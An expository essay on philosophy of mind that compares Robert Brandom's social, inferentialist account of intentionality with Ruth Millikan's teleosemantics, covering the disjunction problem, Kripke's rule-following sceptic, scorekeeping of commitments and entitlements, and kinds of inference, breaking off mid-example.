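# Brandom's social account of intentionality and its biological rival

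## What has to be explained when a thought is about something?

Thoughts and utterances have intentionality, which means that they are about something. A belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk and the fridge, but a puddle is not about anything. This technical term, which the philosopher Franz Brentano revived in 1874, has no special connection with doing something on purpose. Robert Brandom, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, explains intentionality by social practices in which people hold one another answerable for what they say. His main biological rival, Ruth Millikan of the University of Connecticut, explains it by the functions that natural selection and similar processes give to the parts and signals of living things.

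A thought's content is what it represents, and this determines what would make the thought correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends both on the weather and on the fact that the belief is about sunshine. In the same weather, a belief that today is hot might be false. A theory of content should therefore explain why a state represents anything at all and why it represents one thing rather than another. Most of the debate has been about the second question.

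The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because the shopper and other readers of English use the mark that way. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that a system or community has without drawing on any other intentionality, so a theory of it cannot appeal to intentions, interpretations or anything else that already has content. The shopper's own wish for eggs is the natural example, though as an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, theorists disagree about which phenomena have original intentionality, and Brandom ascribes it to communities rather than to individuals taken singly.

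### Why error is the hard case

Thoughts relate to things in an odd way. Nobody can kick the present king of France, because there isn't one, but somebody can believe that he is bald. Somebody can also want to buy a sloop without wanting any particular sloop. Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, takes both examples from the older literature and recounts how philosophers tried to deal with such oddities by considering which states of affairs would bring about a given thought and which would not. He thinks this approach was reasonable, but it does not by itself account for the fact that thoughts can be wrong.

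Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's brain state is directed at the paper, but its content is *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between the two. A theory that cannot assign the content *cat* to the state on this occasion cannot describe it as a mistake. And if a state could never be mistaken, it is hard to see how it could represent anything.

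So something has to fix the standard by which the state counts as correct or incorrect. What the thinker consciously has in mind cannot fix it, because nobody who uses the concept *cat* has envisaged all the cases to which it does and does not apply. Nor can the thinker's dispositions to call things cats, since these include dispositions to make mistakes. Brandom concludes that the standard goes beyond both, and that a theory of content must explain where it comes from.

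The simplest naturalistic proposal is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Suppose a person reliably goes into a certain state, P, on meeting porcupines, and also on meeting echidnas, which are spiny too. We would like to say that P means *porcupine*. But on this proposal P means *porcupine-or-echidna*, so the person who goes into P on meeting an echidna has made no mistake. Any other animal that reliably caused P would widen its content in the same way.

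A defender might answer that the theory concerns kinds of causes, so a single echidna on a dark night could count as an exception. Brandom replies that we can always define the kinds differently. Porcupine-or-echidna is a strange kind, but it correlates with P better than porcupine does, and reliability alone gives no reason to prefer the narrower kind. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content.

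Reliability also tends to pick out the wrong link in a causal chain. When a bell makes a dog salivate, the chain runs from the bell through the air to the dog's eardrums, auditory nerve and salivary glands. Each stage can have an abnormal cause, so the later stages correlate more closely with the salivating than the bell does. If the best correlation fixed the content, the dog's response would be about its own nerves.

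Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, based his theory of content on information. On his definition, a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold. Indication in this sense can never be false, so Dretske had to explain how a representation can be. He proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

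### From natural selection to content

An account of content would be circular if it rested on orders or intentions, because these already have content. A soldier ought to march north-west because his sergeant ordered it, and a painting ought to hang a certain way up because the painter intended it. A tool's function raises the same problem if it comes from what the designer had in mind. Biological functions avoid the problem, because nobody needs to have intended hearts to pump blood. Brandom grants that modelling the standards of thought on biological functions involves no hidden circularity, and he calls Millikan's the most sophisticated attempt to do it. Teleosemantics is the general name for theories of this type.

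Millikan's account starts from selection. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise. The pumping helped animals survive and breed, and so helped produce more hearts, but the noise did not. When an effect explains in this way why a trait was reproduced or kept, Millikan calls it the trait's proper function. She set out the idea in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* and returned to it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989).

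A trait can have a proper function that it is unable to perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. The causal theory lacked this distinction between what a thing does and what it is for. The distinction brings in only a modest sort of norm, which teleosemanticists generally take to be descriptive, and nothing follows from it about what anyone ought to do. A proper function doesn't have to come from evolution over many generations. Millikan allows that learning and the social transmission of behaviour are also forms of selection, which matters for concepts that a person acquires within a lifetime.

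The remaining step brings in the system that uses the representation. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it produces a signal by slapping the water with its tail, and the beavers that consume the signal dive. To find the signal's content, Millikan looks at the past occasions on which diving benefited beavers and so helped to preserve the response. She then asks how the splash had to correspond to the world for diving to bring that benefit in the usual way. There had to be danger near that place at that time, so this is what a splash represents. A beaver that splashes when nothing threatens misrepresents, and its neighbours waste energy diving.

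The splash does not need to be very reliable. False alarms may outnumber true ones, as long as the true ones have come often enough to make diving worthwhile. On Dretske's definition of indication, by contrast, a single false alarm under the same background conditions would mean that no splash indicated danger. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) applies Millikan's distinction to monkeys' alarm calls, where again the behaviour of the animals that hear the call determines when it is true.

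Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system sends a signal when something small, dark and moving passes, and its prey-catching system responds by flicking the tongue. The prey-catching system exists because it fed ancestral frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where the tongue landed. So on Millikan's account the signal means something like *frog food there*, although the visual system responds only to size, darkness and motion.

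### The bacteria and the bar magnet

An even simpler example, and the standard test case, is bacteria that contain magnetosomes. The American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation* describes these as membrane-covered crystals of iron compounds, arranged in chains. The chains passively align the cell with the surrounding magnetic field. Dretske discussed a Northern Hemisphere species for which oxygen is toxic. Magnetic north also points downwards in its home waters, so a bacterium that follows its magnetosomes swims away from the oxygen-rich surface. The magnetosomes respond to the magnetic field and lead the bacterium to water with little oxygen.

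If someone holds a bar magnet near the bacterium so that the local field points up, the bacterium follows the field to the surface and dies. Dretske doubted that this was a case of misrepresentation, though it looks like a very elementary one. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free water lies, they have misrepresented its location. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local field, they have done so correctly, and in Dretske's words the mechanism is "functioning perfectly well". He saw no way to choose between these descriptions. The magnetosomes indicate the safe water by indicating the field, so any selection for indicating the water was also selection for indicating the field.

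Dretske responded in 1986 by proposing that a creature can represent something distant if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it, because then no fixed list of nearer stimuli could be the content instead. This excludes the bacteria, which may be acceptable, but it also seems to exclude inborn perceptual systems, which surely can misrepresent. Barry Loewer also objected that learning stops at death, so the list of nearer stimuli is eventually complete. Dretske appears to have dropped the condition as a general requirement in 1988.

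Millikan instead asks what the rest of the bacterium does with the signal, and what had to be true for this to have helped its ancestors. They benefited from reaching water with less oxygen, not from swimming towards magnetic north as such. On her account, the alignment of the magnetosomes therefore represents the direction of such water, and the bar magnet causes it to misrepresent that direction. As Brandom describes the difference, Millikan can consider the response a representation produces as well as its causes.

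Millikan's verdict depends on the bacteria's evolutionary history, and philosophers use a simplified version of that history. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) reports south-seeking bacteria of this kind in the Northern Hemisphere, where the standard story has them swimming north. The example still works as an illustration, but on a theory like Millikan's, a claim about what a real bacterium represents is partly a claim about its evolutionary past and could turn out to be false.

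The argument depends on the difference between what a process selects *for* and what merely comes through it. Brandom illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. A box sorts marbles by size and lets only the small ones fall to the bottom. If all the small marbles in the batch happen to be red, only red marbles reach the bottom. The box has selected red marbles, but it has selected them for being small, since a small blue marble would have fallen through and a large red one would not. In the same way, Brandom suggests, Millikan can say that selection favoured magnetosomes for leading bacteria to less oxygen, not for indicating pressure or magnetic fields.

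The comparison with the marble sorter works better for pressure than for magnetic fields. Redness doesn't help a marble get through the box, and higher pressure, which just comes with depth, doesn't help save the bacterium. But the bacterium reaches safety by means of the magnetic field, and a history of selection for the result is also a history of selection for the means. The marble sorter alone therefore does not resolve Dretske's doubt. Millikan's attention to the consumer is supposed to resolve it, since the field, unlike the oxygen, makes no difference to the bacterium once it has arrived.

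Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's theory by imagining creatures called the kimu, some of which acquire, by mutation, a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state does not represent red. It represents something like *fewer snorf this way*, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. She argues that a tortoise's perception of food is about nutrition, even though the tortoise cannot see that a plant is nutritious, so the property that causes a state must be distinguished from the property the state represents. Her reply is consistent, but an interpretation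 that seems natural for a bacterium sounds strained for an animal with tastes of its own. Critics have taken this as a reason to tie content more closely to what the senses can detect.

### Two heirs of Wilfrid Sellars

Brandom and Millikan agree that content involves norms, at least in the sense that a contentful state comes with a standard it may fail to meet. They also agree that facts about how people are disposed to respond cannot supply that standard. Both inherited the problem from Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), an American philosopher who taught at Yale and later at Pittsburgh. Sellars held that the rules of a language prescribe regularities in its use and do not merely describe them. Millikan (2020), in *El padre, el hijo y la hija* ("The Father, the Son and the Daughter"), counts both herself and Brandom as his students. She studied with him at Yale and received her doctorate there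 in 1969 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2024). Brandom was his student in a looser sense. He took his doctorate at Princeton, and Brandom (2018) calls Sellars "my philosophical hero and former colleague".

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars made two claims that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that science is the measure of all things when it comes to describing and explaining the world. He also held that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it. Brandom (2026), in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, recalls that his teacher Richard Rorty called Sellars's admirers right-wing Sellarsians if they favoured the passage on science and left-wing Sellarsians if they favoured the passage on reasons. Brandom places Millikan on the right and himself on the left.

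Millikan and Brandom also took different things from Sellars, who likened the rules of language to the rules of chess, and learning a language to the evolution of the honey bee's dance, which spread because it had survival value. Millikan builds on the bee comparison. Her norms are the uses that proved useful in the past, and a present use can depart from them even if no one has judged it wrong. Brandom looks for the source of the standard in the practice of speakers who treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect.

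## Why does Brandom start from social norms?

Brandom set out his account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Its opening chapter argues that the standards by which thoughts are correct or incorrect come from social practice, and it gets there mainly by ruling out other sources. Put as numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. Someone who judges that things are a certain way takes on a responsibility, and the concepts in the judgement determine what the person is responsible for. Content therefore involves norms.
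2. These norms cannot all be explicit rules, because applying a rule correctly would require a further rule. Some norms must be implicit in what people do.
3. A norm implicit in practice cannot be a mere regularity in behaviour. Any finite run of behaviour fits many regularities, so it does not determine which acts were mistakes.
4. Dispositions do not help, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.
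5. Norms enter the world when creatures treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect.
6. Treating an act as correct can itself be a mistake, so even a whole community's verdict does not settle whether someone has applied a concept correctly.
7. This mutual assessment gives utterances and thoughts their content, so original intentionality belongs to communities.

The chapter itself is less orderly, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* considers it one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. Each of the steps is open to dispute.

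### Judging as taking responsibility

Descartes distinguished minds from bodies by the special way we know our own thoughts. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) reads Kant as instead distinguishing thinkers from everything else by what they are answerable for.

The theory of judgement that Kant inherited held that to judge is to classify, so judging that Fido is a wolf would be putting him under the heading *wolf*. But a person who says "if Fido is a wolf, we should leave" also puts Fido under that heading, without judging that he is one. On Brandom's reading of Kant, whose point Gottlob Frege later made fully explicit, a person who asserts that Fido is a wolf also endorses the claim and is open to criticism if it is false. Kant took the whole judgement, and not the single concept, as the basic unit of thought because nobody can be right or wrong in merely saying "wolf".

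On this view, concepts are rules that determine what a person has become responsible for. Someone who calls a coin copper has made a mistake if the coin is brass, even if they cannot tell the two metals apart. Brandom wants to know how a concept comes to bind people in this way.

Nearly everyone, including Millikan, accepts that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) distinguishes this claim from the stronger one that speakers therefore *ought* to use words in certain ways. Jerry Fodor, Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and others reject the stronger claim. If they are right, "correct" may mean little more than "true" here, and nothing follows about responsibility.

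Brandom's position differs a little from the one these critics attack. The dispute is mostly about whether a word's existing meaning creates obligations, whereas he holds that norms give words their meaning in the first place. One could reject those obligations and still accept his claim. But then the fact that content has correctness conditions does not establish his claim, and the case for his theory has to rest on what it explains.

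### The regress of rules

Kant thought of norms as explicit principles, like laws. Brandom takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein a reason why not all norms can be like this. Suppose a person uses "green" correctly by following the rule "apply 'green' to green things". The rule consists of words, which people can also misapply. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, adapts an example from Nelson Goodman in which someone takes the rule to require "green" for green things until tomorrow and for blue things from then on. We could add a second rule to exclude that reading, but the second rule could be misread too, and would need a third.

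Sellars had found a similar regress in language learning. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, and the rules were sentences, a child would need to know a language before learning one.

So at some point people must use words correctly without consulting a rule. Brandom concludes that some norms are implicit in practice and that explicit rules depend on them. English speakers say "big red barn" and notice at once that "red big barn" is wrong, though few of them could state the rule. Brandom credits the American pragmatists, especially John Dewey, with giving this know-how priority over explicit principles.

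The regress shows that following a rule cannot always involve interpreting one, but it is less clear that only a norm can stop the regress. A trained habit would also stop it, and a habit is neither right nor wrong. Brandom therefore needs a separate reason for thinking that habits are not enough. In *Making Meaning*, Reinikainen (2024) says that he began his doctoral research as a supporter of Brandom but then decided, mostly because of Stephen Turner's work, that he had to give up the idea of norms implicit in practices.

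### Kripke's addition case

Brandom argues that a norm implicit in practice cannot be just a regularity in what people do, with a mistake being a departure from it, because no stretch of behaviour has a single regularity. Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 may go on with 12, 14, 16 or with 13, 19, 20, and some mathematical rule fits each series. The numbers already written do not make either continuation a mistake. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result.

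Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, gave the best-known version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added a number larger than 56. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quaddition or "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are smaller than 57;
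- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quaddition as well as addition. The sceptic concludes that you should answer 5 if you want to keep using "plus" as you did before.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but some fact ought to make it false. The sceptic does not question your memory, and lets you appeal to anything in your past behaviour or your mind. Appealing to a general rule you learned for adding leads back to the regress, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. And if nothing made it true that you meant addition in the past, the same holds for what you mean now.

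A more promising answer is that you were disposed to say 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three problems with this. One is that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so nobody is disposed to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be an ordinary glass, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give her the potential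 to be world champion.

The problem that matters most to Brandom is error. Suppose Smith never carries when she adds, and so gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and is bad at it. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function and computes it perfectly. The causal theory of content ran into the same difficulty with the echidna. Finally, a disposition only concerns what a person *will* say, whereas Kripke holds that someone who means addition *should* say 125, whatever she is disposed to say.

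Hattiangadi thinks that Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly. A defender of the dispositional view can appeal to what people are disposed to say when they are rested and attentive and have time to check their work. It is hard, though, to describe these conditions without defining them as the conditions in which people get the answer right. Philosophers are still trying, and Jackman's *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* is a recent reply to Kripke that relies on dispositions.

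The argument also works by elimination, so it depends on having listed every option. Millikan's proper functions are not explicit rules, mere regularities or present dispositions, and nothing so far counts against them.

### Attitudes and statuses

Brandom next looks at how creatures respond to one another's behaviour. A bare regularity contains no mistakes, but someone can *treat* an act as a mistake by shouting or hitting, without using words or concepts. In one of his examples, members of a prehistoric community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular kind of tree. Other members beat anyone who tries to enter without one.

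The neighbours who beat an intruder treat him as not entitled to enter, which is a normative attitude. Actually being entitled to enter is a normative status. The attitude and the status can differ, since the neighbours may beat a visitor who holds up the right leaf in bad light, even though he is entitled to enter. But nobody would have this entitlement if nobody ever treated anyone as having it. Brandom traces the idea that statuses depend on attitudes to early modern writers on law such as Samuel Pufendorf, who held that obligations are not part of nature and exist because intelligent beings impose them.

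Brandom rejects the view that the correct use of a word is whatever the community accepts. Kripke's own solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, comes close to this view. On his solution, we may say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases. Brandom has two objections. First, only the members of a community literally assess anything, and they disagree, so we would have to decide whose judgement counts, which is already a question about norms. Second, what most members are disposed to accept is another finite pattern, which the sceptic can reinterpret as before.

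The other objection concerns objectivity. If a whole tribe treats a gesture as the proper way to greet people, then it is the proper way, and they cannot all be mistaken. But when everyone believed that the sun went round the earth, everyone was wrong. They had made themselves answerable to how the sun and the earth move, and their agreement could not change that. If the community's verdict determined which uses of a concept are correct, such errors would be impossible.

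Brandom has to reconcile two of his own claims, that people's attitudes create statuses and that a status can differ from what everyone takes it to be. In an otherwise generous discussion of the book, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that social practices could provide this much objectivity. Brandom calls the doubt understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. His solution relies on scorekeeping, the running record that each participant keeps of everyone's commitments and entitlements. Each scorekeeper distinguishes between what a speaker takes to follow from a claim and what really follows, and can draw the same distinction for the whole community.

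### "Norms all the way down"

The neighbours at the hut may beat the wrong person, or beat the right person too hard, so sanctions can themselves be correct or incorrect. Brandom adds a case in which the penalty involves no pain. The community might respond to an intruder by no longer permitting him to attend the weekly festival. This penalty changes what he may do, so we cannot describe it without normative words. To explain what the ban amounts to, we would have to mention how people respond to someone who breaks it, and these responses may be proper or improper in turn.

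On this view, the correct use of a concept is the one people would be right to accept, rather than the one they do accept. To explain what makes their acceptance right, we appeal to further norms and assessments. This is what Brandom means by saying that it is norms all the way down.

This regress of assessments differs from the one Brandom used against explicit rules, though they look alike. Nobody could begin to follow a rule if they first had to interpret it by another rule, and that one by another. But a person can treat an act as wrong without anyone first assessing that judgment. Only the theorist's description has no end, because it never reaches facts free of norms.

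Hattiangadi argues that the gerrymandering objection comes back at this point. Suppose John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not in others. Later she does punish him. Her dispositions are as finite as anyone's, so they fit countless other hypotheses as well as the hypothesis that she was holding John to a claim about red. Emma cannot settle which claim she was holding him to by having a particular one in mind, because Brandom's story starts with creatures that do not yet have concepts.

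She can cite passages where Brandom explains attitudes, at least initially, as dispositions to impose sanctions, and allows that a sanction may be as simple as causing pain. Salis (2019) replies in *Implicit Norms* that a correct understanding of sanctions and an expressivist reading of Brandom together meet the challenge. Roughly, on an expressivist reading, normative words make explicit what participants are already doing, rather than name ingredients from which a theorist could construct norms.

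This kind of reply seems right about Brandom's aims. He says that he does not try to replace normative vocabulary with naturalistic vocabulary, and the festival example shows that he did not intend every sanction to be like a blow with a stick. But dispositions failed because they could not single out one norm from among many, and Brandom avoids the same failure by using norms in his description from the start. A dispositionalist could fairly complain that the two theories have not faced the same test. Critics can also object that these norms have no natural explanation.

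### Why only communities have original intentionality

Brandom thinks assessment has to involve other people, even though a person alone could presumably wince at her own mistakes. His reason comes from a difficulty in Kant's view that rules bind people only if they acknowledge them. If a person also decided what the rules required, whatever seemed right to her would be right, and she would not have bound herself to anything.

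Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, treats Kant's position as the middle stage of a history. Obligations first came from the commands of superiors, which Kant replaced with self-legislation. In Brandom's telling, Hegel then divided the authority between people. A speaker decides whether to call a coin copper, but not what else she commits herself to by doing so. Other people hold her to those commitments, and she and they recognise each other's authority.

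This is the basis for the claim that only communities have original intentionality. When someone describes a chess program as wanting to protect its queen, the program's intentionality may be derived, like that of the shopping list. But the members of a community of the right kind interpret one another, and their utterances get their content from this activity rather than from a theorist who describes it. On this account, individuals have beliefs only because they take part in such practices.

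Blackburn argued in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) that communities are no better placed than individuals to answer the sceptic. Someone who corrects a sum she did yesterday has also judged the same answer twice, at different times. Brandom can reply that she is free to excuse her own mistakes because nobody else is there to object. But two people can also agree to excuse each other's mistakes, and it is hard to see why adding a second person should make what seems right actually right. Brandom needs the second person to have genuine authority, which again presupposes norms.

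### How past use binds future use

*Making It Explicit* focuses on people who assess one another here and now, while Brandom's later work gives more weight to history. *How to synthesize the traditions of pragmatism and analytical philosophy?* (Brandom, 2026) describes three hundred years of progress in which Kant recognised that thought is normative and Hegel recognised that social practices, each with its own history, institute the norms. The pragmatists then saw that implicit norms come before explicit ones, and Sellars put the giving of reasons at the centre of language. Sellars hoped to move analytic philosophy from its Humean phase to its Kantian phase, and Rorty said that Brandom aimed to move it on to a Hegelian one.

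Brandom also thinks that Hegel can answer Kripke's question of how any series of past uses could bind people in a new case. He develops this answer, which he calls rational recollection, in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on Hegel. His model is a common-law judge, who may have no statute to apply and only earlier decisions to go on. Faced with a new case, she selects some of these decisions as precedents and sets others aside as mistakes. She then states a principle that those precedents were gradually revealing, and decides the new case by it. The next judge will treat her decision the same way, and may set it aside.

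Chemistry offers an example outside the law. Antoine Lavoisier believed that all acids contained oxygen. When Humphry Davy found that hydrochloric acid contained none, chemists could have decided that it was not an acid. Instead, they decided that Lavoisier had been wrong, and they could then describe the concept's history as people slowly finding out what acids are.

On this view, Kripke's sceptic is right that past uses alone do not determine one rule. People select a rule when they recollect those uses as progress towards it, and they are answerable for their choice. A judge who ruled that "plus" had always meant quaddition would have to show that this made better sense of the earlier uses, and later judges could overrule her.

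It is uncertain whether this answers the sceptic. A judge could find many principles in the same decisions, and the standards she uses to choose among them also have only a finite history. Also, if later users help determine what earlier users meant, nothing yet settles whether some of today's uses are correct. Brandom accepts much of this. On his account, each judge presents the principle as having been in force all along, though later judges can still revise it.

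A sceptic might also explain each decision by the judge's mood or her breakfast, and deny that she was following any principle. In his lecture *Genealogy and Magnanimity*, Brandom finds in Hegel two ways of seeing the relation between norms and attitudes, which he calls generous and mean-spirited. The sceptic's way is mean-spirited, like that of the valet who thinks no man a hero because he sees only his master's private wants. Brandom recommends the generous attitude, which means looking for the norm that the decisions served. But this recommendation is itself a norm, so someone who doubted that there were any norms would have no new reason to accept it.

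Reinikainen grants that Brandom's approach solves the problem of finite use in principle, but still rejects the approach. A chain of justifications must either end or go on forever, and he thinks Brandom cannot explain how it could avoid ending in a premise that has already been used or one that has no support.

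## How do commitments and entitlements give a sentence its content?

The people who beat intruders at the hut have norms, but a visitor who holds up a leaf is not saying anything that could be true or false. Brandom argues that for some of a practice's moves to have content, its participants must, besides having norms, give and ask for reasons. A sentence's content is its role in this exchange: what would be a reason for it, what it would be a reason for, and what it rules out. Philosophers call this view normative inferentialism.

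### Making a claim

Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, holds that a person who asserts something licenses her hearers to repeat the claim and use it in their own reasoning, and takes on responsibility for justifying it if suitably challenged. This responsibility stays with her when others rely on her word. If Ben repeats what Ana told him and a third person objects, Ben can refer the objector to Ana instead of finding his own reasons. If Ana can't give any reasons, she loses the authority she claimed, and nobody can rely on her word for this claim any longer.

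Someone who makes a claim is committed to it, but may or may not be entitled to it. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom argues that any practice of giving reasons needs both statuses. If a commitment never brought further commitments, asserting something would accomplish nothing. We could perhaps make sense of someone who believes that cows look goofy and insists that nothing follows from it, but not of someone whose beliefs were all like that. And if people were always entitled to their commitments, there would be no point in asking for reasons.

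A competent speaker is entitled to an assertion by default, without having to justify it first. The speaker keeps that entitlement until someone makes an incompatible claim with at least as good an initial entitlement. Ordinary conversation can therefore proceed without endless demands for reasons, although an unchallenged claim may still be false.

### Three relations among claims

Keeping track of what people are committed and entitled to requires knowing how one claim bears on another. Brandom defines three relations between claims *p* and *q*:

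- Commitment-preserving inference: anyone committed to *p* is thereby committed to *q*. Suppose Ben thinks that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops. If Ana says that a certain yacht is in the harbour, Ben will count her as committed to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not.
- Entitlement-preserving inference: anyone entitled to *p* is also entitled to *q*, other things being equal. A red sky at night is a reason to expect fine weather, but a falling barometer can cancel it.
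- Incompatibility: commitment to *p* rules out entitlement to *q*. A person can promise to spend all of tomorrow in the office and also to drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon. She is then committed to both and entitled to neither.

Commitment-preserving inference is a wider version of deduction, and entitlement-preserving inference is a wider version of induction. They are wider because most of the inferences involved do not depend on logical form. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, takes two examples from Sellars. If one town lies east of another, we can infer that the other lies west of it, and if we see lightning now, we can infer that thunder will follow soon. These are material inferences, which are good because of the content of words like "east" and "lightning". For Brandom, the second inference is good even without the premise a logician might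 add, "if there is lightning, there will be thunder", and people with no word for "if" could make it. The conditional lets them say that the inference is good, and so argue about it.

Incompatibility yields a further kind of entailment. Let I(*p*) be the set of claims incompatible with *p*. Then *p* incompatibility-entails *q* if I(*q*) is a subset of I(*p*), so that whatever rules out *q* also rules out *p*. Being a mammal entails being a vertebrate in this sense, because everything that rules out being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, also rules out being a mammal. The converse fails, because being a reptile rules out being a mammal but not being a vertebrate.

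Brandom argues that incompatibility entailment is the strongest of the inferential relations. Suppose that *p* incompatibility-entails *q* and that Ana is committed to *p*. She must then be ready to answer challenges to *p*. To challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, so every challenge to *q* is also a challenge to *p*. By taking responsibility for *p*, Ana also takes responsibility for *q*, and by licensing others to assert *p*, she licenses them to assert *q*, so she is committed to *q*. A similar argument shows that inferences that preserve commitment also preserve entitlement, since Ana cannot vindicate *p* without vindicating what it commits her to. The derivation assumes that challenges are always incompatible claims. But Brandom calls this only the paradigm case, and someone who asks "How do you know?" challenges a claim without asserting anything.

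When Ana asserts *p*, a scorekeeper first adds *p* to her commitments, along with everything he thinks it commits her to. He then adds the entitlements he thinks follow. Finally, he cancels her entitlement to any claim incompatible with any of her commitments. Brandom identifies the content of a sentence, roughly, with the rule a scorekeeper uses to get from any earlier record of commitments and entitlements to the updated one.

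The distinction between commitment and entitlement makes it easy to describe people with inconsistent beliefs. Brandom imagines a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that the bacteria in a sample are *E. coli*, which are Gram-negative. She then sees the sample turn purple under a stain, which means they are Gram-positive. She is committed to both claims but entitled to neither, and has to decide whether to suspect the symptoms or the stain. Brandom thinks theories that define a belief by its causal effects have trouble describing such cases, because nobody can be in two states that cause incompatible behaviour.

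### Perception, action and the parrot

Brandom includes perception and action as ways into and out of the practice of reasoning, because it would be hard to see how reasoning could concern the world if it only led from sentences to other sentences. In perception, a person responds to a red thing by committing herself to the claim that it is red, without inferring this from anything. In action, she responds to a commitment such as "I shall raise my arm" by making it true. Our bodies limit which of these responses we can learn. Without instruments, nobody can learn to report radio waves or to emit them.

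Reliable responses alone do not amount to concepts. Iron reliably rusts in wet places, and a motion detector reliably turns on a porch light when something large goes by, without having concepts. Brandom's main example is a parrot trained to say "That's red!" whenever it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a human observer and sound the same. But the parrot does not treat its utterance as a reason to call the thing coloured or to deny that it is green, and it cannot answer if someone questions it. A human reporter commits herself to these consequences, which is why her words make a claim.

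The parrot is presumably awake and aware of its surroundings. Brandom's *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* calls this capacity sentience, which we share with cats, and contrasts it with sapience, which concerns understanding. To make a claim, a speaker must understand at least some of what follows from it, but Brandom does not say how much. Small children who name colours are presumably a borderline case. He intends the requirement for any community, including one of extraterrestrials or digital computers. Whether today's language models keep score is a further question.

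Reliability still matters, because scorekeepers take it into account. If Ben treats Ana as a reliable reporter of red things, he takes her report as a reason to make the same claim himself. He may still reject a particular report if he knows something about the lighting that she doesn't. The causal link between red things and Ana's reports thus supports an inference from a commitment Ben attributes to her to one he may undertake himself.

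Brandom treats action similarly. A person may reason that only opening her umbrella will keep her dry, and conclude that she shall open it. Her wish to stay dry consists in her endorsing inferences of this pattern, rather than serving as a missing premise. In much the same way, accepting a conditional consists in endorsing the inference from its first part to its second.

### Weak, strong and hyper-inferentialism

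How much of a sentence's content comes from inference? Brandom distinguishes three answers:

- Weak inferentialism: a sentence could not have the content it has unless at least some of its inferential connections were as they are. Brandom thinks that nearly everyone can accept this, including those who explain content by reference and truth.
- Hyper-inferentialism: inferences between sentences are *enough* to determine content. This works for "and", whose meaning is given by the rules for inferring to and from sentences that contain it. It fails for "red", since someone who knew only that scarlet things are red and red things are coloured would not know how to apply the word to what she sees.
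- Strong inferentialism: inference is enough to determine content if we understand it broadly. It then includes material inferences, incompatibilities and the connection between the circumstances in which it is right to use a word and the consequences of using it, even if neither is itself a sentence.

Brandom defends strong inferentialism. He imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun white things. People who use that culture's word for white endorse the step from seeing something white to shunning it, even though the seeing is not a premise and the shunning is not a conclusion stated in words. This endorsement is part of why their word means something a little different from ours.

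### One conversation in two records

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest kind of score as a list of a person's commitments, with a star beside each one to which the person is entitled. Suppose that Ana and Ben see a man at the door. Ben knows that he is Carl, one of his students, but Ana has never heard of Carl. The conversation involves four claims:

- D: The man at the door is a doctor.
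- C: Carl is a doctor.
- S: The man at the door is still a medical student.
- T: Ben teaches the man at the door.

Both of them treat D and S as incompatible, and T as a good but inconclusive reason for S. Only Ben thinks D commits a speaker to C.

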